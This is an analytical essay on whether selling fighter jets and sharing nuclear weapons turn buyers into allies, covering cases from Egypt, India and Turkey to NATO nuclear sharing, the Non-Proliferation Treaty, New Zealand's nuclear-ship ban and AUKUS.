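Britain won no new allies by selling dreadnoughts, but a navy could run one for years without its builder's help. A jet fighter needs its maker's support for as long as it flies, often thirty years or more, so if any arms sale can turn a buyer into an ally, a fighter sale should.

### Why a fighter ties buyer to seller

An air force that buys a fighter usually relies on the maker for much of its pilot and mechanic training, engine overhauls and spare parts. It also needs the maker's help to add a new missile, because that requires rewriting the aircraft's software, and makers seldom hand over the code.

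The F-35, an American stealth fighter that about 20 countries fly or have ordered, makes buyers even more dependent on the United States. Its users draw spare parts from a shared pool that the American government controls. The aircraft recognises enemy radars by comparing their signals with data files that specialists, mostly in the United States, have to keep up to date. In March 2025, after rumours of a remote "kill switch", the Pentagon's F-35 office denied that one existed. Even without one, Washington could make the aircraft much less useful within months by withholding parts and updates.

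But dependence of this kind has limits. In the 1970s Iran bought 79 F-14s, then the most advanced American naval fighters. Needing American parts did not stop it from leaving CENTO, its American-backed alliance, in 1979. Washington cut off the spare parts after that year's revolution, but Iran flew F-14s throughout its eight-year war with Iraq by stripping some aircraft to repair others and smuggling in parts.

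In *The Myth of the Export Fighter*, Pietrucha (2019) argues that buyers want the training, supplies and advice more than the aircraft. His main evidence is two fighters that nobody bought. In the late 1970s President Carter barred sales of front-line fighters to most countries outside NATO, so two American makers designed export-only models. Northrop spent over a billion dollars on the F-20, and the other maker designed an F-16 with an older engine. The US Air Force flew neither, so it could not offer buyers years of shared training and parts. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because President Reagan soon let the same buyers have the full F-16, which was already in service and large-scale production.

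### Who changes supplier, and why

In *Sourcing Air Supremacy* (2019), Ray Rounds, a US Air Force officer, examined 294 cases after 1991 and found that countries changed the state that supplied their fighters in only 22, or 7.5 per cent. Because switching is expensive and disruptive, he asked why any country does it. The table sorts the 22 changes by main cause. The last column is an inference about what each cause implies for alliances.

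| Main cause of the change | Cases | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Another seller offered a capability the buyer wanted | 7 | Alignment need not change at all |
| The buyer's fleet came from a political bloc it no longer belonged to | 7 | Alignment changed first |
| The buyer faced a serious threat and could not rely on its supplier | 7 | Doubts about the supplier came first |
| The buyer wanted to build aircraft at home | 1 | Alignment need not change at all |

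About two thirds of the changes therefore had political or security causes, and one third depended on the aircraft's capability. Poland, in the second row, joined NATO in 1999 with an air force full of Soviet designs and chose the American F-16 a few years later. Egypt is in the third row. The United States held back F-16s after the Egyptian army seized power in 2013, and in 2015 Egypt ordered Rafales from France and MiG-29s from Russia, though it continued to take American military aid. Brazil, the only case in the last row, chose the Swedish Gripen in 2013 because Sweden would share the technology.

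In none of these categories does a sale precede an alliance. This doesn't prove that it never happens, since Rounds set out to explain why states change suppliers, not why they change allies. He also studied the 22 changes of supplier much more closely than the 272 cases without one. Many threatened states may have distrusted their supplier but stayed with it.

Change is also less rare over a country's lifetime than per purchase. If a country bought fighters five times, with the same 7.5 per cent chance of changing supplier each time, its chance of changing at least once would be

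1 − 0.925⁵ ≈ 0.32

or about one in three. The real chance must vary a great deal, because some countries quarrel with their suppliers far more than others.

Bribes can also influence which fighter a state buys, and a bribed purchase is little evidence of whom the state wants as an ally. Rounds found one change, Austria's, that none of his causes explained, and he lists corruption among the things his theory needs to handle better. Pietrucha notes that Lockheed paid Prince Bernhard of the Netherlands $1.1 million to secure a sale of its F-104 fighter.

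### Buying American, and whether supply has spread

*Why Buy American?* (Vucetic and Tago 2014) concludes that, other things being equal, a state is more likely to buy American fighters the more it is embedded in American security and economic hierarchy. "Hierarchy" here means that one state accepts some authority from another. The political scientist David Lake, who developed the idea, looks for signs such as American troops on a country's soil, a lack of alliances independent of the United States, a currency tied to the dollar and heavy reliance on American trade.

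This fits the view that sales follow alignment, but it doesn't show which came first. Vucetic and Tago compared countries' ties to the United States with the fighters in their air forces at a single point in time, and those fighters might be 30 years old. A country could have bought American fighters because it hosted an American base, accepted the base to get the fighters, or done both because it feared a neighbour.

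Rounds lists Vucetic and Tago among the scholars who found that the supply of fighters had spread across more countries since the early Cold War. If so, changing supplier should be fairly common. Rounds found instead that a few producers still dominate. He attributes the difference to second-hand aircraft, which SIPRI records under the country that ships them. Pietrucha gives the early example of Norway, which passed its American-designed F-86 Sabres on to Portugal and Saudi Arabia and so would look like a supplier of fighters, though it made none.

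Rounds recoded such transfers according to their context. In 2002, for example, Poland agreed to take used MiG-29s from Germany for almost nothing. Rounds counts this as no change because, although Poland had gained a Western supplier, it was getting more of the Soviet-designed aircraft it already flew. After recoding, he sees little spreading. According to a summary of his talk, he goes further and argues that the network has become more centralised since the Cold War.

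SIPRI's coding is right for asking who shipped an aircraft, but Rounds's is better for asking who could stop it from flying, which matters more for alliances. However, recoding by context requires judgement, and a stricter or looser rule would change the figure of 22. Both studies find that politics strongly affects where states buy, so they disagree more about how to count than about politics.

### The engines Britain sold to Moscow

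In 1946 Britain agreed to sell the Soviet Union some of the best jet engines in the world, the Rolls-Royce Nene and Derwent. Britain was short of money and wanted trade, and Stafford Cripps, the minister responsible, supported the sale. The two countries were still formally allies under a 20-year treaty signed in 1942, so the sale followed an alliance, though both sides were already losing faith in it.

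Soviet engineers copied the British Nene engine and put it in the MiG-15. In November 1950 the MiG-15 began fighting American aircraft over Korea, where British forces were fighting too. One of its opponents, the US Navy's Panther, used a Nene built under licence in the United States.

By then Britain had helped to found NATO, less than three years after agreeing to the sale. The Soviet Union formally ended the 1942 treaty in 1955, when West Germany joined NATO. The sale evidently won no lasting goodwill, but this is an easy test for the view that alliances follow threats. The sale did not create the long dependence that is supposed to give sellers of fighters influence, because the Soviet Union needed nothing more from Britain once it could copy the Nene.

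### Egypt changed sides twice

Egypt is a better test. In the early 1950s it flew British jets, but Britain, France and the United States were limiting arms sales in the region. In February 1955 Israeli troops raided Gaza, which Egypt controlled, and exposed the Egyptian army's weakness. President Nasser asked the United States for weapons but would not accept its conditions. That September he announced that he would buy MiG-15s, bombers and tanks from Czechoslovakia, which was acting for the Soviet Union.

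The arms deal did push Egypt away from the West. It was one reason the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for the Aswan Dam in July 1956. Nasser then nationalised the Suez Canal, and Britain, France and Israel invaded. Without the deal, Egypt might have stayed on workable terms with Washington for longer. But Nasser had already refused to join the Baghdad Pact, a British-backed alliance against the Soviet Union, so he was wary of siding with the West even before the deal.

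Egypt did not sign a treaty of friendship with the Soviet Union until 1971, 16 years after the first arms deal. In those years it fought Israel twice and lost most of its air force in 1967, so it needed Soviet help much more. The aircraft sales began the relationship, but the wars seem to have done more to deepen it.

Egypt's second change of sides is easier to interpret. Its air force was almost entirely Soviet-equipped in 1972, when President Sadat expelled most of the Soviet advisers. After the 1973 war he turned to the United States because he thought only it could get Israel to return Egyptian land. The Soviet Union withheld spare parts and stopped India from supplying them. In March 1976 Sadat ended Egypt's treaty with the Soviet Union, citing the dispute over parts. American Phantom fighters arrived in 1979, six months after Egypt made peace with Israel.

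So in the 1970s the political change came first and the American fighters came later. Soviet control over spare parts may even have hastened the end of the Soviet-Egyptian treaty. Moscow could punish Egypt by withholding parts, but this could not keep Egypt as an ally and gave it another reason to leave.

### India bought MiGs and then asked for American squadrons

India agreed to buy the Soviet MiG-21 in August 1962 and signed a treaty with Moscow nine years later. The order of events suggests that the sale led to the treaty. India wanted a supersonic fighter because the United States had given F-104s to Pakistan. Britain and the United States tried to talk India out of the MiG, but the Soviet Union would let India build it at home and pay in rupees.

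Two months later China attacked across the Himalayas, and Prime Minister Nehru asked President Kennedy for squadrons of American fighters. India's new arms deal with the Soviet Union had not brought it Soviet protection. India moved closer to Moscow after 1965, when the United States stopped supplying arms to both India and Pakistan during their war.

India and the Soviet Union signed their treaty in August 1971, when millions of refugees were fleeing from East Pakistan into India, war with Pakistan looked likely, and Washington had just revealed its secret contacts with China. The two countries promised to consult if either was attacked and not to help the other's enemy, but they did not promise to fight. This was a level 3 change because it began a new alliance, though a fairly weak one.

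The threat explains the date of the treaty better than the MiG-21 does. It also largely explains the choice of partner, since the Soviet Union was the only great power willing and able to worry China on India's behalf. The MiGs may still have helped by giving the two governments nine years of dealings with each other. Showing that the MiGs were necessary would require evidence that Indian officials rejected the treaty on political grounds and then accepted it to protect their supply of aircraft.

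The F-104s that led India to Moscow suggest that a sale can affect the buyer's enemy more than the buyer. Arms supplies had a similar effect in the Horn of Africa. According to Pietrucha, the United States supplied F-5 fighters to Ethiopia in 1966 as part of a package that secured access to a listening post there. It sent more in 1975, but Ethiopia's new revolutionary government then turned to the Soviet Union. Neighbouring Somalia, which had a friendship treaty with Moscow, invaded Ethiopia in 1977 and ended the treaty when the Soviet Union armed Ethiopia. The arms supplies helped to end that alliance, but only because two of Moscow's customers were at war.

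### Turkey lost the F-35 and stayed in NATO

The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 because Turkey had bought the Russian S-400 missile system, which Washington feared would gather information on how to detect the F-35. Turkey had been helping to make the aircraft and planned to buy 100. It lost a supplier for its next fighter (level 1) and its share of a joint allied project (level 2), but it did not leave NATO or ally with Russia. In October 2025 it ordered 20 Typhoons from Britain, turning to another NATO member much as it had after the American embargo of 1975.

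Fighters gave Washington some bargaining power over NATO's membership. Turkey held up Sweden's entry, and President Erdoğan openly linked his approval to a sale of American F-16s. Turkey's parliament approved Sweden in January 2024, and the State Department approved the sale within days. Sweden had applied because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but the sale may have helped determine when it joined. Rounds concludes that arms sales give the seller access to a buyer but only limited leverage, and exchanging 40 new aircraft for Turkey's vote on one new member seems consistent with that.

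The F-35 dispute moved closer to a settlement in 2026, though mostly through promises. In July President Trump promised to lift the sanctions over Turkey's Russian S-400 missiles and said he would consider selling it the aircraft, as Pamuk and Hayatsever (2026) reported in *US will lift sanctions on Turkey, possibly sell F-35 fighter jets*. American law forbids the sale while Turkey has the missiles. One proposal was to send them to a third country, but Russia might object because its sales contracts restrict who may use its weapons. Erdoğan claimed to have a commitment for five F-35s, according to Xinhua's *Trump says to lift sanctions on Türkiye, consider selling F-35s* (2026).

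On 30 November the Turkish defence minister, Yaşar Güler, visited the Pentagon and asked for the original 100 aircraft on the original terms. His American counterpart, Pete Hegseth, praised Turkey's importance to NATO but made no commitment on the F-35, as Nikitas (2026) wrote in *Η Τουρκία ζητά 100 F-35 από τις ΗΠΑ*. Turkish journalists quoted Güler as ready to give up ownership of the S-400s, according to The Levant Files' *Turkey Ready to Relinquish S-400 Ownership in Bid to Rejoin F-35 Programme* (2026). On 2 December Trump announced that Turkey had agreed to give up ownership and would get the aircraft. The Pentagon still wanted proof beforehand that the missiles had left Turkey, bianet's *Trump* (2026) reported. A day later Turkish officials said the talks on sanctions and the F-35 were continuing, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Defense officials*.

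If Turkey does give up the missiles, it will have met the American demand after more than seven years. That would be a success for denial at level 1, but weaker evidence about level 3, because Turkey was an ally before, during and after the dispute.

### Allied doubts about the F-35

In 2025, other allies began to doubt whether they should depend on the F-35, and they later asked similar questions about American AI models. Trump had started trade wars with allies, talked of annexing Canada and Greenland, and briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. He also mused about selling allies fighters with limited capabilities to preserve American superiority, as BNN Bloomberg's *Canada receives its first F-35 jets from U.S., as full order remains* (2026) reports.

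Canada has come closest to changing a contract. In January 2023 it agreed to buy 88 F-35s, but Prime Minister Mark Carney put the order under review soon after taking office in 2025. The review was supposed to end that year but was still under way in October 2026, when the first two aircraft arrived. Canada has committed money for at least the first 16 and ordered spare parts, according to paNOW's *Canada still reviewing F-35 purchase after RCAF received its first jets* (2026). It may buy fewer than 88 and add Swedish Gripens.

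Saab, which makes the Gripen, designed its offer around Canada's worries about dependence. It would build the aircraft with Canadian firms, some of which are named in *If Canada picks the Gripen fighter, these local firms would help Saab* (Pugliese, 2026). Saab and its Canadian partner CAE also say Canada would keep control of critical information about the aircraft's systems (Ritchie, 2026, *Saab says pilot training will take place in Canada if Ottawa buys*). Canada would still depend partly on the United States, because the newest Gripen has an American engine and Washington can block its export.

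A mixed fleet could also affect how the two countries work together. They run North America's air defence through a joint command, Norad, and in January 2026 the American ambassador said Norad would have to change if Canada did not buy all 88 jets. That would be a change at level 2, but so far the ambassador has only warned of it. Neither government has proposed ending the alliance.

European governments had also voiced doubts by the end of 2025, but none of those in the table had cancelled a signed F-35 contract.

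| Country | What was said | What was bought or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal | In March 2025 the defence minister said American unpredictability had to count in choosing a new fighter | No F-35 contract existed |
| Spain | In August 2025 the government ruled out the F-35 in favour of European aircraft | No F-35 contract existed |
| Denmark | In March 2025 the head of parliament's defence committee regretted having chosen the F-35 | In October 2025 the government decided to buy 16 more |
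| Switzerland | Politicians called for cancellation after American tariffs and a price rise | The government kept the purchase but expected to get fewer than the planned 36 |
| Britain | Commentators questioned its reliance on American parts and software | In June 2025 the government announced plans for 12 more |

Denmark's decision is the most surprising, since Trump was demanding Danish territory. Denmark already flew the F-35, so a second type would have meant another set of parts, simulators and trained mechanics. It still feared Russia, too. The countries that ruled the F-35 out, or seemed likely to, had not yet bought it. This suggests doubts about an ally affect future orders more than existing ones, and their full effect may not appear until the 2030s or 2040s.

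Europe's own replacements are slow and uncertain. France, Germany and Spain planned a joint fighter for about 2040, but at the end of 2025 the two main companies, Dassault and Airbus, were still arguing over who should lead the work. Britain, Italy and Japan made more progress on an aircraft for 2035, and signed a treaty in 2023 to manage it. Their project ties Japan to two states that are not its allies, through shared factories and closer alignment, but it has not produced a defence pact. All three countries also depend on the United States for defence and fly the F-35.

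In November 2025 Trump said that the United States would sell F-35s to Saudi Arabia, and the two governments signed a defence agreement the same month. The two countries had been close for decades, so the sale can hardly have caused the relationship. An earlier refusal did not end the relationship either. When opposition in Congress stopped Saudi Arabia from getting more F-15s in 1985, it ordered British Tornadoes, but American troops still came to defend it against Iraq five years later. In September 2025 Saudi Arabia also signed a mutual-defence pact with Pakistan, which had not sold it any fighters.

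### What would show that a sale caused an alignment

The order of events can rule out some claims, but a treaty that follows a sale was not necessarily caused by it, as India's case shows. A convincing case would be a state that received fighters, faced no new threat, and then made political concessions to the seller that similar states without the fighters did not make. Cabinet papers would help if they showed that ministers made those concessions to protect their supply of parts.

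Sellers offer their best fighters to states that are already friendly, so buyers will usually look like better allies even if the aircraft have no effect on the relationship. To measure that effect, researchers need a case where a seller refused for reasons that had little to do with the buyer.

Carter's restrictions on arms sales might provide a test. They followed an American election and stopped sales to many countries whose behaviour hadn't changed. If fighter sales create alignment, countries that wanted the F-16 in those years but couldn't buy it should have drifted away from Washington, compared with similar countries that had bought front-line American fighters just before. Researchers could measure the drift using United Nations votes, joint exercises and basing agreements. Two facts would weaken the comparison. Carter made exceptions, including F-15s for Saudi Arabia, and Reagan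 lifted the restrictions within a few years, so a country that expected the policy to change might have waited to buy.

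## Nuclear weapons: sharing, refusal and the alliances they strained

A country that cannot buy an American fighter can usually buy a French or Russian one. But nobody sells nuclear weapons, so an ally that is refused them has to accept protection, build its own or do without, and its survival may depend on the outcome. Nuclear weapons should therefore be more likely than other weapons to break alliances, as Gallois and de Gaulle expected them to.

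### Who owns the bombs, who flies them and who must agree

In nuclear sharing, allies without nuclear weapons host a nuclear ally's warheads and may deliver them in war if the nuclear ally consents. NATO's version uses American B61 bombs dropped by fighter aircraft. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* that the United States kept about 100 of these bombs at six air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey.

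Vaults under the aircraft shelters at Kleine Brogel in Belgium hold 10 to 15 nuclear bombs. An American squadron guards and maintains them, and would hand them to the Belgian air force if ordered to. Belgian pilots train to deliver them in Belgian aircraft. Turkey hosts more bombs, 20 to 30, but its role is smaller because they are for American aircraft. Turkey does not let those aircraft stay permanently, so they would have to fly in during a crisis.

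Several governments would have to agree before a European pilot dropped one of these bombs. If Britain joined the mission, it would need approval from NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, the American president and the British prime minister, according to Fortune's *The UK is buying F-35 fighter jets capable of carrying nuclear weapons* (2025). Every NATO member except France belongs to the planning group, which decides by consensus.

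These rules do not give the allies a veto over American nuclear weapons in general. The United States could, for example, fire a missile from a submarine without asking Belgium. Belgium cannot use the American bombs on its soil unless the United States releases them, and NATO calls American control and custody of those bombs "absolute".

American control was once much looser. In 1960 a congressional committee found that some allies could have launched the weapons on their own, particularly those on aircraft ready for immediate take-off. President Kennedy halted deployments until security improved, and from 1962 the United States fitted the weapons with coded locks. According to Bruce Blair, an American nuclear security expert cited by Kristensen and colleagues, the code was eight zeros until 1977, and this was an open secret.

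### From the 1957 stockpile to the Nuclear Planning Group

American planners in the early 1950s thought that only nuclear weapons could stop the larger Soviet armies from overrunning Western Europe. The first of these weapons arrived there in September 1954. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, France and West Germany began to discuss sharing nuclear weapons (Alberque, 2017, *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*). Their talks pushed Washington to make its own offer. At a summit in Paris that December, NATO agreed to stockpile American warheads in Europe. The United States would keep custody of them, and in war the president could release them to NATO's supreme commander, who is always an American.

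West Germany, which would have been the main battlefield, wanted more say than this. Other governments on both sides of the Cold War feared that it and many other countries might build their own bombs. In February 1963 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, told Kennedy that eight more countries could have nuclear weapons within ten years.

The United States first proposed the Multilateral Force in December 1960. By 1963 the plan was for a fleet of surface ships carrying nuclear missiles, each with a crew from several NATO countries. It would let West Germany help handle the weapons while ruling out a German bomb.

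Most governments involved disliked the plan. Britain had wanted bombers and submarines, not surface ships, and worried about giving West Germans access to nuclear weapons in peacetime. France thought the fleet would strengthen American leadership of NATO. The Soviet Union considered mixed crews a step towards a German bomb. Ludwig Erhard, the West German chancellor, worsened these fears in 1964 when he said that West Germany and the United States would share nuclear weapons between themselves if the other allies did not agree.

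Britain then suggested an Atlantic Nuclear Force, made up mostly of British bombers and British and American submarines, with a smaller mixed-crew part. President Johnson concluded that anything West Germany accepted would be intolerable to Britain, and vice versa. In December 1964 he ordered officials to stop pressing allies to agree, and he leaked the classified order to a newspaper so that Moscow and the plan's supporters in the State Department would notice.

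Officials called the fleet a "hardware" solution and contrasted it with "software", meaning consultation, planning and training. In mid-1965 McNamara proposed a committee to work on the software. In September 1966 Erhard told Johnson that nobody expected hardware any longer, provided the German people knew what voice they would have in nuclear strategy. NATO created the Nuclear Planning Group that December. At first only seven countries sat on the group at a time, but West Germany had a permanent seat, according to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group (NPG)*.

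The dispute lasted six years and changed the terms of the alliance (level 2), but no country left NATO over it. West Germany wanted a share in the weapons but got a seat on a committee, and it stayed because it had no other protector against the Soviet Union. This is close to what one would expect from Glenn Snyder's account of Cold War alliances.

### A treaty drafted around the arrangement

While NATO argued about the fleet, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Under Article I, states with nuclear weapons promise not to transfer them, or control over them, to anyone. Under Article II, states without them promise not to receive them. These articles do not obviously allow a Belgian pilot to train with an American nuclear bomb, and the two superpowers spent much of the negotiation on that point.

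The first American draft, in August 1965, barred transfers into the "national control" of a non-nuclear state, which left room for a multilateral fleet. The Soviet draft a month later barred non-nuclear states from any right to "participate in the ownership, control or use" of nuclear weapons. This would have ruled out the fleet, and perhaps NATO's existing arrangements too. Spurgeon Keeny, a White House adviser, thought the Soviet Union might drop the words that threatened the existing arrangements if the United States gave up the fleet.

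The two governments made roughly that bargain in New York in September 1966, when a small group of negotiators spent about a week going through the two articles word by word. The Soviets dropped their proposed bans on "participation", on training and on placing weapons in allied countries. In return, the treaty forbade transfers to groups of states as well as to individual states, which ended the Multilateral Force. Both sides also agreed that the treaty would not govern control of the weapons in a general war. Washington could therefore say that the bombs stayed under American control for as long as the treaty applied.

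American officials wanted to make sure that the Soviets would not later interpret the treaty differently. In April 1967 they gave the Soviet delegation a written summary of what they had told their allies about the treaty, including that it allowed nuclear planning and the deployment of American weapons on allied territory. The Soviet delegation accepted the paper without comment and did not raise NATO again in the talks.

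Russia has argued since 2014 that NATO's nuclear sharing breaks the treaty. *Negotiations on Articles I, II of the NPT* (2025), from the PIR Center, a Russian research institute, calls the compromise essential to the treaty but says the Soviet Union only "allegedly" accepted sharing as lawful. Alberque, who worked at NATO when he wrote his study, relies largely on American and NATO records. These show that the Soviet Union neither commented on the written summary nor signed it. But they also show that Soviet officials said several times that they did not object to consultation within NATO, and the deleted words are hard to explain if Moscow thought it had banned sharing.

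### Britain took American help and France left the command

Four allies of nuclear powers had very different experiences.

| Ally | What happened over nuclear weapons | Highest level of change | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Received American designs and missiles from 1958 | 2 | Both governments wanted to repair relations after Suez |
| France | Built its own bomb and left NATO's integrated command in 1966 | 2 | De Gaulle wanted independence before France had a bomb |
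| China | The Soviet Union promised a sample bomb in 1957 and withdrew the offer in 1959 | 3 | Ideology and the rivalry between Mao and Khrushchev |
| New Zealand | Barred nuclear ships, and lost the American defence commitment in 1986 | 3 | It faced little threat, so the ban seemed cheap |

Britain worked on the wartime atomic bomb with the United States, but a 1946 American law cut Britain off. Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. That progress and the Soviet launch of Sputnik helped persuade the United States to resume cooperation, and the two countries have exchanged nuclear materials and technology since the Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958.

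Two years later Britain cancelled its own long-range missile, Blue Streak, and chose to rely on Skybolt, an American missile that British bombers could launch. In late 1962 the United States cancelled Skybolt, which was expensive and kept failing its tests. The decision threatened to leave the British bombers without a useful weapon, though Washington had not meant to punish Britain. Kennedy met the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, at Nassau that December and agreed to sell him Polaris missiles for submarines. Britain assigned the submarines to NATO but kept the right to use them alone if its supreme national interests were at stake.

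Britain still builds its own warheads and submarines, and a prime minister can order a launch without American permission. But its current Trident missiles come from a stock it shares with the US Navy, and they return to the United States for maintenance. If American support ended, Britain's force would probably decay over some years. Britain could have responded to the cancellation of Skybolt by ending its reliance on the United States, but it bought another American missile because developing its own would have cost much more.

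France, which had tested its own bomb in February 1960, got far less help. Kennedy offered it Polaris too, but de Gaulle refused in January 1963 because France had neither the submarines nor the warheads for the missile and he did not want to place a French force under NATO.

Alberque dates France's gradual withdrawal from NATO's military command from 1959, before the first French nuclear test, so the timing does not support the idea that the bomb led France to leave. In September 1958 de Gaulle had proposed that the United States, Britain and France direct nuclear strategy together, and Washington had refused. The withdrawal ended in March 1966, when de Gaulle demanded that NATO's headquarters and all foreign troops leave France. He was also responding to a lower risk of war after the Cuban missile crisis, and American and West German troops would stand between France and the Soviet army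 whatever he did.

The bomb probably still made it easier for France to take the final step of leaving NATO's integrated command. The historians Badalassi and Gloriant write that it encouraged a "partially illusory" belief that France had fully recovered its independence. But Britain also had the bomb, and it stayed. Greece had no bomb when it left in 1974 in anger over Turkey's invasion of Cyprus, and it returned in 1980. France returned in 2009 but still does not take part in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group.

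### The bomb that China did not get

The Soviet Union and China signed a mutual-defence treaty in 1950. In October 1957 Moscow promised China a sample atomic bomb and technical data. In June 1959 it wrote that it would not send them, citing its talks with the United States and Britain on banning nuclear tests. The next summer it withdrew well over a thousand experts from Chinese factories and laboratories, many of which had nothing to do with weapons.

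The treaty formally lasted until 1980, but Soviet and Chinese troops fought each other on their border in 1969. The alliance had lost its effect long before it expired, so this was a level 3 change.

China and the Soviet Union were quarrelling before the Soviet Union refused to help China build a bomb. In 1956 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, denounced Stalin without consulting Mao Zedong, and he then sought peaceful coexistence with the United States, which Mao regarded as weakness. In 1958 Mao took a Soviet proposal for a joint submarine fleet as an attempt to control China's coast. A few weeks later China shelled islands held by Taiwan, risking a war with the United States. Khrushchev had good reason to fear that China would draw the Soviet Union into such a war, and a Chinese bomb would have made that fear worse.

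But the refusal also did harm, because it led Mao to believe that Moscow would sacrifice Chinese security for an agreement with Washington. China named its bomb project 596, after the year and month of the Soviet letter, and tested its first weapon in October 1964. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had signed a partial test ban the year before, and China denounced it as an attempt to keep the bomb from others.

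The Sino-Soviet split fits poorly with the view that alliances follow threats. The United States was hostile to both China and the Soviet Union in 1959, which should have held them together. But they disagreed about how dangerous the United States was and how to deal with it, and they came to see each other as serious military threats only later. Ideology and the two leaders explain the start of the split better than either threats or nuclear weapons do.

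The Sino-Soviet alliance would probably not have lasted much longer even if Khrushchev had sent China the bomb. Mao wanted nuclear weapons partly so that China would not have to rely on Moscow, and the two countries would have kept arguing over Stalin, Taiwan and the United States. Khrushchev's refusal seems to have hastened the break and made it more bitter.

### New Zealand's ban on nuclear ships

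New Zealand, Australia and the United States had been allies since the ANZUS treaty of 1951. In July 1984 New Zealand elected David Lange's Labour Party, which had promised to bar nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships. The US Navy would not say which of its ships carried nuclear weapons. In early 1985 New Zealand turned away the destroyer USS *Buchanan*, which had conventional engines but could carry nuclear depth charges.

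The United States reduced intelligence sharing, stopped joint exercises and, in August 1986, suspended its obligation to defend New Zealand. New Zealand wrote the ban into law the next year. The treaty is formally still in force, and Australia remained allied to both countries. The suspension was a level 3 change by the definition used here, because it left one part of an alliance without effect.

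New Zealand's rift with the United States is much harder to attribute to another quarrel than China's case is, because the two governments had no serious dispute apart from the ships. Lange said he wanted to stay in the alliance, and polling for a government inquiry in 1986 found that most New Zealanders wanted both the alliance and the ban. They could not have both because of how the United States operated its nuclear weapons.

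New Zealand was willing to risk losing American protection because, with no hostile power nearby, the loss seemed unlikely to matter. But it had been just as remote in the 1970s, when the alliance was sound. The argument over the ships caused the break, although New Zealand's remoteness made it possible.

American policy mattered as much as New Zealand's. Japan, Denmark and Norway also had policies against nuclear weapons on their territory in peacetime, but American warships kept visiting because those governments did not insist on knowing whether the ships carried them. Washington feared that these allies would follow New Zealand's example. If Lange had not insisted on knowing either, he could probably have kept both a formal ban and the alliance, though many of his supporters would have objected.

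The case still seems to count, even though nuclear weapons were 40 years old by then and no longer new, because the claim has no time limit for a weapon's effects. The consequences were mild. New Zealand did not move towards the Soviet Union, and it continued to share intelligence with the United States and its closest partners. An American warship visited again in 2016, after New Zealand's prime minister was satisfied that it complied with the law.

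In the mid-1980s the United States had defence commitments to about 40 countries. It suspended only one of these over nuclear weapons, its commitment to New Zealand, or roughly 2.5 per cent of the total. Counted by ally, level 3 change was rare even with nuclear weapons, but it did happen.

### Do bombs abroad deter enemies or reassure allies?

Statistical research can compare many more allies than these four. In *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014) asked whether a nuclear power must station weapons on an ally's territory to protect it or whether a treaty is enough. They built a dataset of nuclear weapons deployed abroad between 1950 and 2000, then compared how often states were attacked depending on whether they had a nuclear ally and whether they hosted that ally's weapons.

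The study found that states allied to a nuclear power were attacked less often, but it detected no further reduction for those that hosted the weapons. It relates this to two ways of making a promise believable. A leader who signs a public treaty will suffer politically for breaking it, while a leader who deploys weapons has already borne the expense, whether or not the promise is kept. The results favour the treaty, and Fuhrmann (2014) concluded that the argument for keeping American nuclear weapons in Europe was "particularly weak".

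Nuclear powers do not choose hosts at random, which makes it hard to tell whether the bombs deter attacks. Suppose that without bombs, host states would be attacked in 4 years out of every 100, because they have dangerous neighbours, and other allies would be attacked in 2. If the bombs halve the hosts' risk, both groups will be attacked in 2 years out of every 100, and the bombs will appear to do nothing. Researchers can adjust for known dangers, such as a shared border with a rival, but probably not for everything that worried governments at the time. West Germany and Norway were both in NATO, but few people thought they were equally exposed to attack.

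Nuclear weapons based in an allied country may influence the ally more than the enemy. In a 2014 statistical study of why states seek the bomb, the political scientist Dan Reiter compared treaties, foreign troops and foreign-based nuclear weapons, and found that hosting nuclear weapons was the commitment most clearly linked to restraint. Another study found that these weapons add little to deterrence. If both studies are right, the weapons do little to deter the enemy but make the host less likely to build its own. This would fit Denis Healey's remark that reassuring the Europeans took far more credibility than deterring the Russians. Selection is a problem for both studies. In Reiter's, a state that agrees to host another country's bombs may already have decided against having its own.

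To persuade West Germany to forgo nuclear weapons, the United States may have had to threaten to abandon it militarily as well as offer it guarantees. Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* argues this from historical rather than statistical evidence on West Germany's interest in the bomb from 1954 to 1969. The usual explanation is that American guarantees were enough. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969. Similarly, in the mid-1970s Washington made clear to South Korea that building a bomb would endanger their whole relationship.

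In this case the alliance determined who got nuclear weapons, which reverses the usual question of how weapons change alliances. Threats to withdraw protection work only on an ally that cannot defend itself alone. France could ignore American objections much more safely than West Germany could, because West Germany and several American divisions stood between France and the Soviet army.

### AUKUS and the lost French contract

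In September 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a partnership to provide Australia with submarines that are nuclear-powered but carry conventional weapons. The United States had previously shared its nuclear propulsion technology only with Britain, under the 1958 agreement. Nuclear submarines can stay submerged for months and travel fast over long distances, which matters to Australia because it is far from likely trouble spots.

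The announcement ended Australia's contract with France for 12 conventional submarines, worth about 90 billion Australian dollars. France recalled its ambassadors from Washington and Canberra. It had never before recalled its ambassador to the United States. The ambassadors soon returned, and in 2022 Australia agreed to pay the French builder, Naval Group, 555 million euros in compensation. France stayed in NATO and continued to work with Australia in the Pacific.

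Australia's change of supplier was a level 1 change. AUKUS also changed the terms on which the three partners cooperate (level 2), since they plan to rotate American and British submarines through a base in Western Australia and to share training and production. It did not create a new defence pact. The agreement contains no promise to fight, and the United States had already been allied with Australia for 70 years and with Britain for longer.

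Australia wanted nuclear-powered submarines mainly because of China's growing navy and its trade pressure on Australia. This does not fully explain why Australia dropped the French submarines, because it had ordered those with China in mind too. It judged that they would no longer be good enough, and the United States was now willing to share better ones. The better submarines therefore explain the change of supplier fairly well, but Australia, Britain and the United States moved closer together because of the threat from China. New Zealand said its nuclear ban would keep the new Australian submarines out of its waters, but the two countries remain allies.

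### Belarus, Britain and the French offer

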